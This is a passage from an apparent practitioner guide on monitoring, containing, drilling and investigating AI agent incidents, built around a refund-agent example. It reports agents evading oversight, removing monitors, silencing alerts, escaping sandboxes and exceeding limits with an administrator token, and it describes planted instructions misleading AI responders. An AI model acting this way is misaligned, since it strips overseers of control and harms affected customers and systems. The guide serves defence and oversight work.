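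A record is usable if an outsider can use it to identify the account that acted, the action, its target, the time and the run. The total number of actions has to come from the receiving systems. If the team took it from the harness log, any action missing from that log would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

A usable record is of little help until a person or system reviews it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks that Rein and Kaufman spent inside OpenAI, partly to estimate how much of its agents' activity the monitors covered. Rein works for METR and Kaufman for Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), they found that monitoring of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may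 have missed about 10% of the traffic it should have reviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the flaws they found.

The share of harmful actions that monitors catch is their coverage multiplied by their catch rate. If monitors see 90% of an agent's actions and catch 85% of the harmful ones they see, they catch about 77% of all harmful actions. This assumes that harmful actions are equally common among monitored and unmonitored actions, but they may be more common among unmonitored ones. The July attack on Hugging Face began in security evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal for testing monitors, sensibly treats coverage and the ability to detect as separate claims that each need their own evidence.

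Monitor outage is easy to undercount. In the Slack case, the monitor kept recording its findings, but no alert reached a person. A check on whether the program was running would have shown no outage. The shop can avoid this by sending a harmless test alert through the whole chain every few minutes and counting an outage whenever the alert fails to arrive. Alerts also need staff available to answer them. Diario TI reports that outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts reach the people responsible only during working hours. A team that answers alerts for 40 hours a week is unavailable for the other 76% of the week.

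Someone who did not make the decisions should score them later, using the receiving system's log. Stopping a harmless agent and ignoring a harmful one both count as wrong decisions. The share of right decisions also depends on which alerts count as serious. OpenAI gave neither of the October cases its highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team at once, and neither run stopped automatically. If the shop scored only its top-rated alerts, it would miss cases like these, so it should also score a random sample of the lower-rated ones. The result is also imprecise when few decisions are scored. For 18 right decisions out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

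### A planted-action test

The catch rate is the only one of the five that shows directly how much a team misses. To measure it, a tester needs to perform known out-of-scope actions without doing harm. Dehghantanha recommends regular "fire-drills" with safe but detectable incidents, mainly to time how fast an agent can be stopped. A version for detection could run as follows:

1. The tester draws up 200 actions that break the written scope and directs them at dummy customers and accounts.
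2. A script carries them out through the agent's normal tools and credentials, at random times over a month. The analysts know that tests take place but not when.
3. The tester keeps a sealed list of the planted actions and decides beforehand what counts as caught, for example that an analyst or an automatic control recognises the action within an hour.
4. At the end of the month, the tester compares the list with the team's records.

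If the team caught 170 of the 200, its catch rate is 85%. The Wilson formula from the previous section gives a 95% interval of about 79 to 89%. That interval covers only the luck of the draw. It would be right if the planted actions were a random sample of the harmful actions the agent will really take, and they are not, because a person made them up. The breakdown by type might look like this:

| Planted action | Planted | Caught |
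|---|---|---|
| Refund to a card that did not pay | 80 | 79 |
| Use of a credential not on the list | 60 | 58 |
| Deletion of a customer record | 40 | 31 |
| Refund split to stay under the limit | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 170 |

The team catches nearly everything in the top two rows and almost no split refunds. If 70% of the agent's harmful actions in real use were split refunds and the other three types made up 10% each, the same monitors would catch about 34% of all harmful actions. The overall rate of 85% depends on the tester's choice of 80 wrong cards and 20 split refunds, so the team should publish the detection rate for each row along with the total.

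Actions that nobody thought of are a bigger problem, because they have no row in the table. Nobody knows what share of the agent's real harmful actions they make up; it could be a fifth or a half. If it is a fifth, and the team catches 85% of the rest, its true catch rate is between 68% (if it catches none of the unforeseen ones) and 88% (if it catches all of them). The lower end is more likely, since the tester and the people who wrote the detection rules probably worked from the same written scope and have the same blind spots.

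Replaying a past incident has the same weakness. After the July attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity through it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment. The replay is useful for checking that a known gap has closed, but the people who improved the monitors already knew what the agents had done.

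A real agent may also behave differently from a script, and differently in tests than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what one might expect, which is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where they misestimated the rates.

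The shop can reduce the problem by asking someone who has never seen its detection rules to write a quarter of the planted actions and reporting the catch rate for those separately. If the team catches 90% of its own colleagues' actions and 50% of the outsider's, the second figure is the better guide to how well it will catch harmful actions it didn't anticipate. Rein and Kaufman, outsiders to OpenAI's monitoring system, found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

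### How far to trust a reasoning monitor

A reasoning monitor is usually another language model that reads what an agent writes while working through its task. It could in principle catch kinds of harm that nobody has written a rule for, but only if the agent states its plan before carrying it out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor if it writes that intention down.

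The October cases are encouraging because both agents considered in their reasoning whether the monitoring should stay on, which left readable warning signs. OpenAI's failure came afterward, when neither run stopped. But these two cases cannot show how often agents exceed their scope without writing anything revealing, because such cases are the least likely to be discovered.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's four-layer detection system. First, classifiers called activation probes, which need little compute, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to miss less, even if that means more false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the reasoning and tool calls of whatever the probes flag, and an investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases. For sensitive work, a further automated step compares the transcript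 with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through, which gives it an estimate of what the probes miss, though only of harm that the reviewer recognises. If the probes let through 60 harmful actions, a 5% sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Diario TI reports that Anthropic's reviewers see only 0.2% of some of the company's internal traffic, and that this traffic included the security evaluations in which its models broke into real systems. A 0.2% sample would have an 11% chance of including at least one of the 60 harmful actions.

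The best published result from real use comes from a single case in September, when a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is fast for ordinary security work, but an agent making three tool calls a minute would have made about 54 before the review began. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart for its frontier training runs and internal coding agents, which would allow up to 90 calls between checks at the same rate.

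UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers do not understand well, and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. Training could cause this if a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, because the model may learn to omit the incriminating reasoning without changing its behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide as a separate subject. After three workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI systems in use, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

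Most companies that deploy agents will not have this choice, because most commercial systems do not expose the model's internal reasoning, as SC Media points out. Some provide a summary, but nobody has verified how closely it matches the computation behind it. An alarming sentence in such a summary is a good reason for the shop to pause the agent and check the payment log. The log is worth checking even when the summary looks harmless, because it would still show three refunds to the same card.

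## Containing an agent and measuring containment

When an alert shows that the shop's agent has made a third $300 refund to the same card, the team can do anything from pausing one tool to stopping every agent the company runs. A mild step may leave the agent another way to issue refunds, while a drastic one may cost more than the refunds did. To choose, the team has to know what each step stops and what it leaves running.

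### Seven steps and what survives them

| Step | What it stops | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the tool involved | New calls to that tool through the harness | Calls already sent, queued jobs, the agent's other tools |
| Restrict the agent to read-only or simulated actions | Changes to real systems | Reading, and leaks through anything the agent may still contact |
| Require a person's approval for each change | Changes that nobody has approved | Harmful changes that a tired or misinformed person approves |
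| Revoke credentials | Use of those credentials by anyone who has a copy | Credentials the team doesn't know about, and tokens that some systems accept until they expire |
| Cut network access | Contact with other machines | Programs and agents already running elsewhere |
| End the process | The agent's own loop | Valid tokens, queued jobs, sub-agents, published code |
| Pause similar agents | The same failure in other copies | Anything those agents have already set in motion |

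The order is roughly from least to most disruptive, but it can change with circumstances. For example, approving every change for a week may disrupt the shop more than an hour without a network connection.

With simulated actions, the harness stops passing refund calls to the payment system and returns a fake confirmation to the agent. No money moves, the agent has no reason to look for another way to issue the refunds, and the team can watch what it tries next. This works only while the agent believes the confirmations, but in AISI's September tests, GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated.

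Ending an agent's process doesn't stop everything the agent has started. Suppose the agent has queued 40 refunds that the payment system will send at 18:00, and has started a sub-agent (a second agent working for the first) to answer emails. If the team ends the main process at 14:00, the refunds still go out at 18:00 and the sub-agent keeps working with its copy of the token. Revoking the token should stop the sub-agent, though perhaps not immediately. Some systems check with the issuer each time a token is used, but others accept any correctly signed token until it expires, which can take a day for the shop's refund token.

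Even full revocation does not remove what the agent has already built. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar advises companies to search for new OAuth apps, changes to code repositories, webhooks (standing instructions that make one system call another when something happens) and notes for other agents. Such notes are a real possibility, since agents in AISI's July runs found and used instructions that an earlier agent had left in public. Published code may be the hardest to recall. The co-founder lists a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious package among the victims of this year's incidents, and stopping the agent would not have removed the package from any of them.

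A company that rents its agent from a vendor controls only some of these steps. According to the same article, practice 6.4 of the October document is for a laboratory to revoke the credentials "under the organization's control". If the vendor stops its model, the mailbox permission and database account that the shop gave the agent stay valid until the shop withdraws them. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should have the authority to stop an agent built into business software. A contract can settle this in advance by letting the shop cut the agent's access without asking anyone and by setting a deadline for the vendor to stop the agent once the shop calls.

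NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to limit in advance what could survive an incident. They recommend infrastructure that is discarded after one use and agents that communicate only through intended channels. They want operators to find and restrict the places where an agent could plant something that restarts it or reopens its access. The agencies single out channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or run a model without monitoring. They also ask operators to build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly.

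According to The Vanguard USA, the shutdown policies that the agencies ask for should cover failed controls as well as unintended activity and trouble with monitors. A failed control is a good trigger because the team can act before any harm occurs. For example, if a software update disables the $500 limit, the shop can pause the refund tool before it issues a $5,000 refund.

Pausing similar agents is easier if the team has already decided which agents are similar. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends in IT Brew that companies divide their agents into small groups. To pause similar agents together, a team might group all those with the same model version and standing instructions, since they are the most likely to fail in the same way.

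### Decision rules based on harm and reversibility

A responder with two minutes to decide needs to know how much harm the agent would do by continuing, and whether anyone could undo it. The shop could agree on rules like these:

| Harm if the agent continues | Reversible? | First step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | Require approval for that kind of action | Automatic; the agent's owner reviews it the same day |
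| Small | No | Pause the tool involved | Automatic |
| Serious | Yes | Restrict the agent to read-only | Automatic; the responder on call decides about credentials |
| Serious | No, or nobody knows | Pause all tools and revoke the agent's credentials | Automatic |
| The agent has reached an outsider's systems or interfered with a monitor | Either | The same, then cut the network and end the process | Automatic for the tools and credentials; a responder for the rest |

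The split refund belongs in the second row. The loss is small, but the customer may not send the money back, so the harness pauses the refund tool while the agent keeps answering questions. If the agent then picks up an administrator's token, the case moves to the fourth row, because nobody can predict what the agent might do with that token.

If a harmful action follows a containment step, the team takes a stronger step. It relaxes a step only after checking that the behaviour has stopped. A responder should save a copy of the agent's memory before ending the process, if doing so causes no delay.

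When the harm is small, the harness can let the agent finish a refund and record it in the accounts before blocking the next one, so that a pause doesn't separate the two steps. The decision trees that Saul recommends also include the consequences of doing nothing, and he would decide who must approve an option by its effect on the business as well as its technical severity. At the shop, the payments manager might approve stopping refunds for an afternoon, but only the director could approve stopping sales for a day.

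CoSAI bases its containment advice on the type of system. For an agent, it recommends disabling tools, tightening authorisation and checking that the agent has no more access than it needs. For a system with a memory, it adds resetting the memory and isolating the session. The shop's table lacks that detail, which matters because an agent that has stored a planted instruction may follow it again after a restart, even with new credentials.

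CoSAI's framework also includes six sample playbooks, all for attacks. The one for prompt injection first checks for planted instructions and ends if it finds none. If the instructions came in a user's message, the playbook suspends the session. If they came in a retrieved document, it filters the document, and if they are in the agent's configuration, it takes the agent offline. It then alerts the security operations centre and logs the incident.

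This playbook would therefore not contain an agent that split a refund unprompted. Even after a real injection, the branch for retrieved documents leaves the agent's tools and credentials in place, although the agent may already be sending money. No branch checks that the harm has stopped. CoSAI's playbook for stolen cloud credentials is a better starting point for agents because it isolates the affected machine and revokes its keys before alerting the analysts.

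*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches the containment method to how people lost control. The paper is about catastrophes in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It divides the costly cases into accidental ones, in which AI systems interact too fast or too closely for people to intervene, and adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control. (The federal definition uses "adversarial" for outside attackers.) Accidental cases call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Adversarial cases call for an escalation ladder, in which people authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

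| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0: measures within a single facility | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, another AI deployed against it |
| 1: restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power |
| 2: widespread shutdown of infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

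All seven of the shop's steps belong in class 0. At that level, the choice of column depends on whether the AI system is working against people. The shop cannot know this at the first alert, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of scope. A company can avoid the problem by starting with an automatic pause and escalating at any sign that the agent is working around it. The paper does not test either approach, but two of its design rules are useful at any scale. Circuit breakers should fail safe, so that the agent is disconnected if the breaker itself breaks. Containment should stay in place until the cause has been dealt with, because removing it earlier brings back the original problem.

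### Six measures of containment

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time to contain | From the first harmful action to the last one that takes effect | Omits how much the agent did in between |
| Actions before containment | Number of out-of-scope actions that took effect | Treats a wrong label and a deleted account alike |
| Blast radius | Systems, data and people the agent's actions affected | Grows as investigators find more |
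| Access revoked | Credentials and permissions that fail when tested / all those the agent held | The team may not know everything the agent held |
| How long containment held | From containment to the next harmful action of the same kind | Has no final value until containment fails |
| Cost of a false stop | Staff time, lost sales and repairs after stopping a harmless agent | Often omits the customers' inconvenience |

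Time to contain runs from the agent's first harmful action until the effects end, which may be long after someone pauses the agent. If an agent makes its first bad refund at 13:50 and the team pauses it at 14:00, but the queued refunds still go out at 18:00, the time to contain is 4 hours and 10 minutes, although a team that stops measuring at the pause will report 10 minutes.

People use "blast radius" in several senses. Saul asks teams to document it for each credential before an incident, so there it must mean what the agent could reach. The measure in the table covers what the agent affected. If the agent could reach 50,000 customer records and altered 300, the blast radius by the table's measure is 300, but the team should also report the 50,000 because the next incident may affect more of them.

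To measure the share of access revoked, the team needs to test each credential against the system that accepts it, because an administrator's screen may show a token as revoked when it still works elsewhere. The team should also list the credentials that still work. If nine of ten credentials fail but the tenth is an administrator's token, reporting "90% revoked" makes the agent seem better contained than it is.

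If the agent runs for two weeks without a repeat, containment has held for at least 14 days. Time when the agent is switched off doesn't count, because it has no chance to repeat anything.

### A worked example at 30 tool calls a minute

Suppose an agent starts making out-of-scope calls at a steady 30 a minute, and the team detects them after 10 minutes. The number of calls made before containment is that rate multiplied by the total time from the first call to containment, as in the damage formula from the first section.

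| Response | Time after detection | Calculation | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness pauses all tools automatically | 5 seconds | 30 × 10.08 | About 300 |
| A person approves the step and revokes the credentials | 22 minutes | 30 × 32 | 960 |
| The team ends the main process, but a sub-agent continues until its token expires | 60 minutes | 30 × 70 | 2,100 |

With an automatic pause, nearly all the actions happen before detection. Pausing the agent in one second instead of five would prevent two actions, whereas detecting the problem in five minutes would prevent 150. With human approval, 660 of the 960 actions happen while people read the alert, find someone with authority and work out which credentials to revoke. The team can shorten that time by naming the person and listing the credentials in advance.

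The totals scale with the number of agents, so ten copies with the same fault would make about 3,000 calls even with the automatic pause. If only one call in 20 did harm, the three responses would allow about 15, 48 and 105 harmful actions from one agent. None of the three would help against a single destructive call. In a case covered later, an agent deleted a database in nine seconds, and only a limit applied before the call could have prevented it.

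The same calculation applies when the agent belongs to an attacker. In December 2026, CISA issued guidance calling for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

### AIR: containment inside the agent's own loop

In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), agents check and contain themselves. A developer writes rules, each with a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident in plain language, and a remedy for the agent to carry out. One rule triggers whenever a coding agent runs code. The agent checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder and, if so, deletes the copy and makes sure no others remain.

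After each step, an agent using AIR evaluates the rules for the tool it has just used. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy, abandons its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. Because the check comes after the step, AIR can't prevent the first harmful action of a new kind.

Xiao and colleagues tried this with three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5, and gave them risky tasks from existing test collections. Adding up their results by category gives these totals:

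| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | Check, then response (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 in categories where repair was possible | 7 s, then 11 s |
| Acts in a simulated household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 9 s, then 22 s |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 12 s, then 26 s |

The 100% repair rate for coding agents leaves out 445 of the 567 incidents, more than three quarters. Those 445 fell into categories where the paper treats the harm as irreversible, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online, so AIR could only write a rule for next time. This supports basing decision rules on reversibility, because a repair step does little for an action that nobody can undo.

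AIR raised no false alarms in 50 harmless household tasks or 35 harmless browser tasks. By the three-over-*n* rule from the section on testing, the true rates could be as high as about 6% and 9%. The browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks, so some of its checks may never have run. Xiao and colleagues report no false-alarm test for the coding agent. Checking made the household and browser agents about 40% slower on harmless tasks. Many companies would accept that delay for payments, but perhaps not for customer chat.

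The high detection rates are also partly due to the set-up. The researchers wrote their rules from descriptions of the same risk categories they tested. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, the detection rate in the coding tasks was about 85%. The tasks also called for risky actions, so the results don't show how AIR would handle an agent that goes beyond a harmless request.

The biggest concern is that the agent judges its own conduct. That may be good enough to catch honest mistakes, but the agents that removed a safety monitor and stopped safety alerts at OpenAI would be poor judges of their own behaviour. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a smaller model alongside the agent to speed up the checks, and passing doubtful cases to a person. A separate model would also be somewhat more independent, especially if the agent could not access it.

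### OpenSec: responders that contain too much

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested AI models as responders to attacks on other systems. In each simulated incident, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to other machines, reaches data and tries to steal it. The responding model has up to 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains, reset accounts and file a report. Some of the evidence contains planted instructions meant to mislead it. Barnes scored each model on its actions, regardless of what its report claimed.

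Four models each handled 40 incidents:

| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Wrong when it acted | First action, average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |

When the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat but usually also contained something harmless. Barnes reports wrong actions as a share of all 40 incidents, which gives 82.5% for GPT-5.2 and 45% for Sonnet, and concludes that Sonnet is partly calibrated. Much of that gap comes from the 15 incidents in which Sonnet contained nothing. In the other 25, it was wrong 72% of the time, little better than the other models. With so few incidents, the remaining differences may be due to chance.

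Barnes's overall score has the same weakness. It deducts nothing when the model fails to contain an attack, and it caps the penalty for wrong actions, so GPT-5.2 scored higher than Sonnet despite acting wrongly in most incidents. Barnes warns against using that score alone to decide whether a model is ready for use. OpenSec also reports a "blast radius" of 0.42 to 0.44, but this is the ratio of wrong to correct containment actions and does not measure how far an attack spread.

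The models looked at trustworthy evidence about the target before 38% to 54% of their containment actions. Planted instructions tailored to the situation influenced the models' actions in 15% to 25% of cases. An attacker could therefore plant evidence that makes an automatic responder shut down a healthy server.

All four models are about a year old, and GPT-5, which AIR used, is older still. Current models may be more or less careful, so the exact rates are not a good basis for choosing a model. OpenSec also did not test human experts on the same incidents, so it does not show whether people would have done better. The method is still useful because a company can run it on the model it plans to use.

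### Automatic or human-approved containment

AIR's agents raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, while OpenSec's responders took wrong actions in most incidents where they acted. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but what the models had to decide may explain part of the gap. AIR's agents answered a narrow question about a step they had just taken, whereas OpenSec's responders had to find the culprit among many machines and accounts while an attacker planted evidence. Automatic containment therefore looks safer when it applies a specific rule to a specific agent.

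How certain an alert has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *c* the cost of stopping a harmless agent, and *h* the harm that stopping at once would prevent, compared with waiting for a person. Stopping automatically pays if

p × h > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (c + h)

In the worked example, waiting for human approval allows 660 more calls. If one in 20 of those calls is a wrong refund of $100, the harm from waiting, *h*, is $3,300. If pausing the refund tool by mistake costs $30 in delays and staff time, pausing is worthwhile when at least 0.9% of alerts are real. If the shop instead shut down all its agents at a cost of $5,000 and prevented no more harm, about 60% of alerts would have to be real to justify the shutdown.

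Some detectors fail to meet even the 0.9% standard. In the earlier base-rate example, only about 0.1% of alerts were real, and pausing an agent for each of the 10,000 daily alerts, at $30 a pause, would cost $300,000 a day. A scope rule, such as one that adds up the refunds for each payment, is much more likely to meet the standard.

Few companies stop agents automatically. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* reports a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance. When an agent exceeds its task, 11% of the respondents block it automatically, 38% need a person's approval first, and 24% just log what it did. Waiting for approval makes sense when the containment step is hard to reverse, such as ending a process halfway through a transaction or cutting off a server that other services need, but it makes much less sense for pausing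 a tool, which someone can undo in a minute.

A company can combine the two. The harness pauses the tools as soon as a scope rule fires, and a person has 15 minutes to lift the pause or take a stronger step. If nobody responds, the tools stay paused. For serious, irreversible harm, the harness also revokes the credentials at once, as in the shop's table. If a program chooses which machine or account to contain, the company can require it to check a trusted record about that target first. OpenSec's models often failed to do this.

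### Rehearsing a shutdown

Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to IT Brew, the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A switch may fail, and Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations prove theirs works with a stand-down drill before giving agents access to their systems. In the drill, they tell an agent to stop, then check that it has no access left and is no longer doing anything. The article recommends running the drill while several agents work as a team, since tests of single agents can miss what agents do together.

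NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend drills, and CoSAI suggests quarterly discussion exercises along with technical drills in which teams test their containment procedures and time themselves. The shop could run a technical drill like this:

1. In a copy of the real environment, the tester starts a refund agent with a sub-agent, a queue of pending refunds and a scheduled job. All customers and accounts are dummies.
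2. At a time the responders don't know, a script makes out-of-scope refunds through the agent's tools until something stops it.
3. The responders follow their usual procedure. They stop the agents through the harness and the receiving systems, because a message asking an agent to stop tests only its willingness to obey.
4. The tester tries every credential the agents held and notes which ones still work.
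5. The tester leaves everything in place for longer than the longest token lifetime and the longest gap between scheduled jobs, here 25 hours, and watches the payment system's log for new activity.

An invented result might look like this:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| First out-of-scope refund | 14:00 |
| Automatic pause, and last call by the main agent | 14:02 |
| Last call by the sub-agent | 14:31, when a responder revoked its token |
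| Last queued refund paid | 18:00 |
| Credentials that failed when tested | 8 of 10 |
| Next out-of-scope refund | 02:00, after the scheduled job restarted the agent |
| Staff time to restore normal service | 35 minutes |

A dashboard that timed the pause would show two minutes, but containment took four hours and then lasted eight hours. Based on the record, the pause should also cover sub-agents and cancel queued refunds, and the scheduled job should check for an active pause before starting anything. Someone also needs to find out why two credentials still worked.

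In a separate drill, the tester should switch off the pause mechanism itself. The mechanism can be made to fail safe if the harness requests fresh permission every 30 seconds and refuses all tool calls when it gets no response. However, a fault in the permission service will then stop every agent, so the organization should record how often this happens and count those events as false stops.

After ten successful drills in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the formula in the section on testing. The shop can run the automatic part of the drill every night on a test agent, and ten months of successful runs would lower that limit to about 1%. It can't wake its staff every night, so for the human part it should record how long each drill took and hold some drills at night or on weekends, when finding someone with authority is likely to take longest.

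## Investigating what the agent did and telling those affected

After containing an agent, a team will want to rebuild the affected systems and resume work. Rebuilding can destroy the only record of what happened, so the team has to copy the evidence first. It can then work out what the agent did and tell the people whose systems or data the agent touched, who may not know about the incident.

### What to save before rebuilding

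SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six kinds of evidence to collect before anything changes: the prompt and its context, the tools the agent had, its actions and decisions, the authority that others delegated to it, the effects on other systems, and its configuration. For the shop's refund agent, the list might look like this:

| What to save | What it can establish | How a team loses it |
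|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which model made the choices | The vendor updates or retires the model |
| Harness version, standing instructions and permissions | What the agent could do and what its instructions were | Someone edits them to fix the problem |
| Prompts and the full text of retrieved emails, pages and files | Whether planted text misled the agent | The author changes the page, or a filter deletes the email |
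| The agent's memory | Whether an earlier run influenced this one | A restart clears it |
| Tool calls, including refused ones | What the agent tried, and in what order | The harness keeps only successful calls |
| Logs of the receiving systems | What changed outside the agent | The logs expire |

Refused calls can show that the agent was looking for a way around a limit, but they are easy to overlook because they did no harm. National Law Review reports that NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to keep them, along with tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs and the model's weights. Normally, only the developer holds a commercial model's weights. A company that rents its agent can ask the vendor to keep the exact version available, but The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that the contract may not cover help with an investigation. According to ExecutiveGov, participants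 in NIST's May workshop also wanted contracts to cover incident notifications.

The agencies also recommend discarding infrastructure after each use, which destroys the evidence unless the logs have already left the machine. Tidwell's *How to Set Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box* proposes sending an agent's logs to isolated storage where nobody can change a record once it is written. This is an untested design, and it protects records only after they arrive, so an agent that switches off its own logging would still leave a gap.

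Logs may also be gone by the time a team investigates. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue explains that new log entries begin replacing the oldest as soon as an incident occurs. She was discussing AI tools that employees use without approval, but the same logs matter when investigating an agent. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often the first to disappear. She has repeatedly asked companies for logs and heard three days later that they couldn't find them or had never kept them. Before an incident, a team can test its logs by picking a harmless action from 80 days ago and trying to find it in every system. It should also settle with its lawyers in advance which records it may keep, since privacy rules may require it to delete some of them.

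### Why a rerun proves little

Giving the agent the same task again may not reproduce what it did, because it may make different choices by chance. If a run has 20 points at which the agent picks its next step, and at each one it repeats its earlier choice 90% of the time, the chance that it repeats all 20 choices is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Conditions have also changed since the incident. The customer already has the refund, the email may be gone, and the vendor may have updated the model. A rerun on live systems could also repeat the harm.

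A saved trajectory can establish what text the model received in the original run, which calls it made, what those calls returned, and in what order. It omits anything that ran outside the harness and cannot establish why the model chose as it did. It is also of little use if someone poisoned the model's training data months earlier. The Legal 500 notes that this kind of tampering leaves no clean log entry and appears only as a subtle statistical shift in the model's outputs.

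The trajectory is still a good starting point for experiments. Suppose the agent paid a stranger just after reading an email that contained a suspicious sentence. The team can load the saved record up to that point, connect the agent to simulated tools and let it choose its next step 200 times, then repeat this with the sentence removed. If the agent pays the stranger in 30 of the first 200 trials and none of the second 200, the sentence very probably caused the payment. If the two rates are about equal, the team should look for another cause, such as unprompted overreach. The experiment requires the original model version. It measures only how strongly the sentence influences the agent, so it can't prove what happened in the run that did the damage.

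### Reconstructing a run

Suppose an employee asks the refund agent to return $900, which is above its $500 limit. An hour later the customer has the money, and nobody remembers approving it. The team collects the logs and merges them:

| Corrected time | Log | Entry | Attempt or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Harness | The agent receives the request | Neither |
| 10:02:40 | Harness | The agent calls for a $900 refund; the payment system refuses | Attempt |
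| 10:03:05 | Harness | The agent opens a configuration file that contains an administrator's token | Neither; it may read this file |
| 10:03:28 | Harness | The agent starts a script | Unclear |
| 10:03:31 | Payment system | An administrator's account raises the agent's limit to $1,000 | Effect |
| 10:03:52 | Payment system | The agent's account refunds $900 | Effect |

To merge the logs, the team has to adjust their timestamps to a single clock. Here the payment system's clock was two minutes slow, so its log recorded the limit change at 10:01:31, before the agent had received the request. Without the correction, the team would have suspected someone other than the agent.

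Next, the team attributes each action to an agent and a credential. The payment log lists the limit change under an administrator's account that two employees share. But the connection came from the agent's machine three seconds after the agent started a script, and neither employee was using that machine, so the agent almost certainly made the change. A request number in both logs would have confirmed this. The team should record how sure it is of each attribution. The inventory of credentials that Saul recommends compiling beforehand saves a lot of time here.

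The team then determines which of the agent's attempted actions took effect. Where the logs disagree, it relies on the receiving system's records, because a call that the harness recorded as timed out may still have gone through, and one that returned a confirmation may have failed later.

The first out-of-scope action was the refused refund at 10:02:40, since the written scope leaves larger refunds to a person. The first harmful action came 51 seconds later, and detection and containment times are measured from then. The earlier time is still worth reporting because a monitor could have stopped the agent then with almost no loss. In this example, only the harness recorded the refusal, so a team that had saved only the payment log would have missed it.

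Finally, the team checks similar agents, as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend. It can search the payment log for every change to a refund limit and every use of the administrator's account, because searching only for the same script would miss an agent that reached the same result another way. The agencies also advise that people verify the key facts and that any model used for cross-checking come from a different family than the agent's, so it is less likely to share the agent's blind spots.

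### How Hugging Face analysed 17,000 events

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 log entries, too many to merge easily by hand. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company ran analysis agents, built on a language model, over the whole log. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the intruder had touched, extracted traces that defenders could search for elsewhere, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours and would usually have taken days.

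Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

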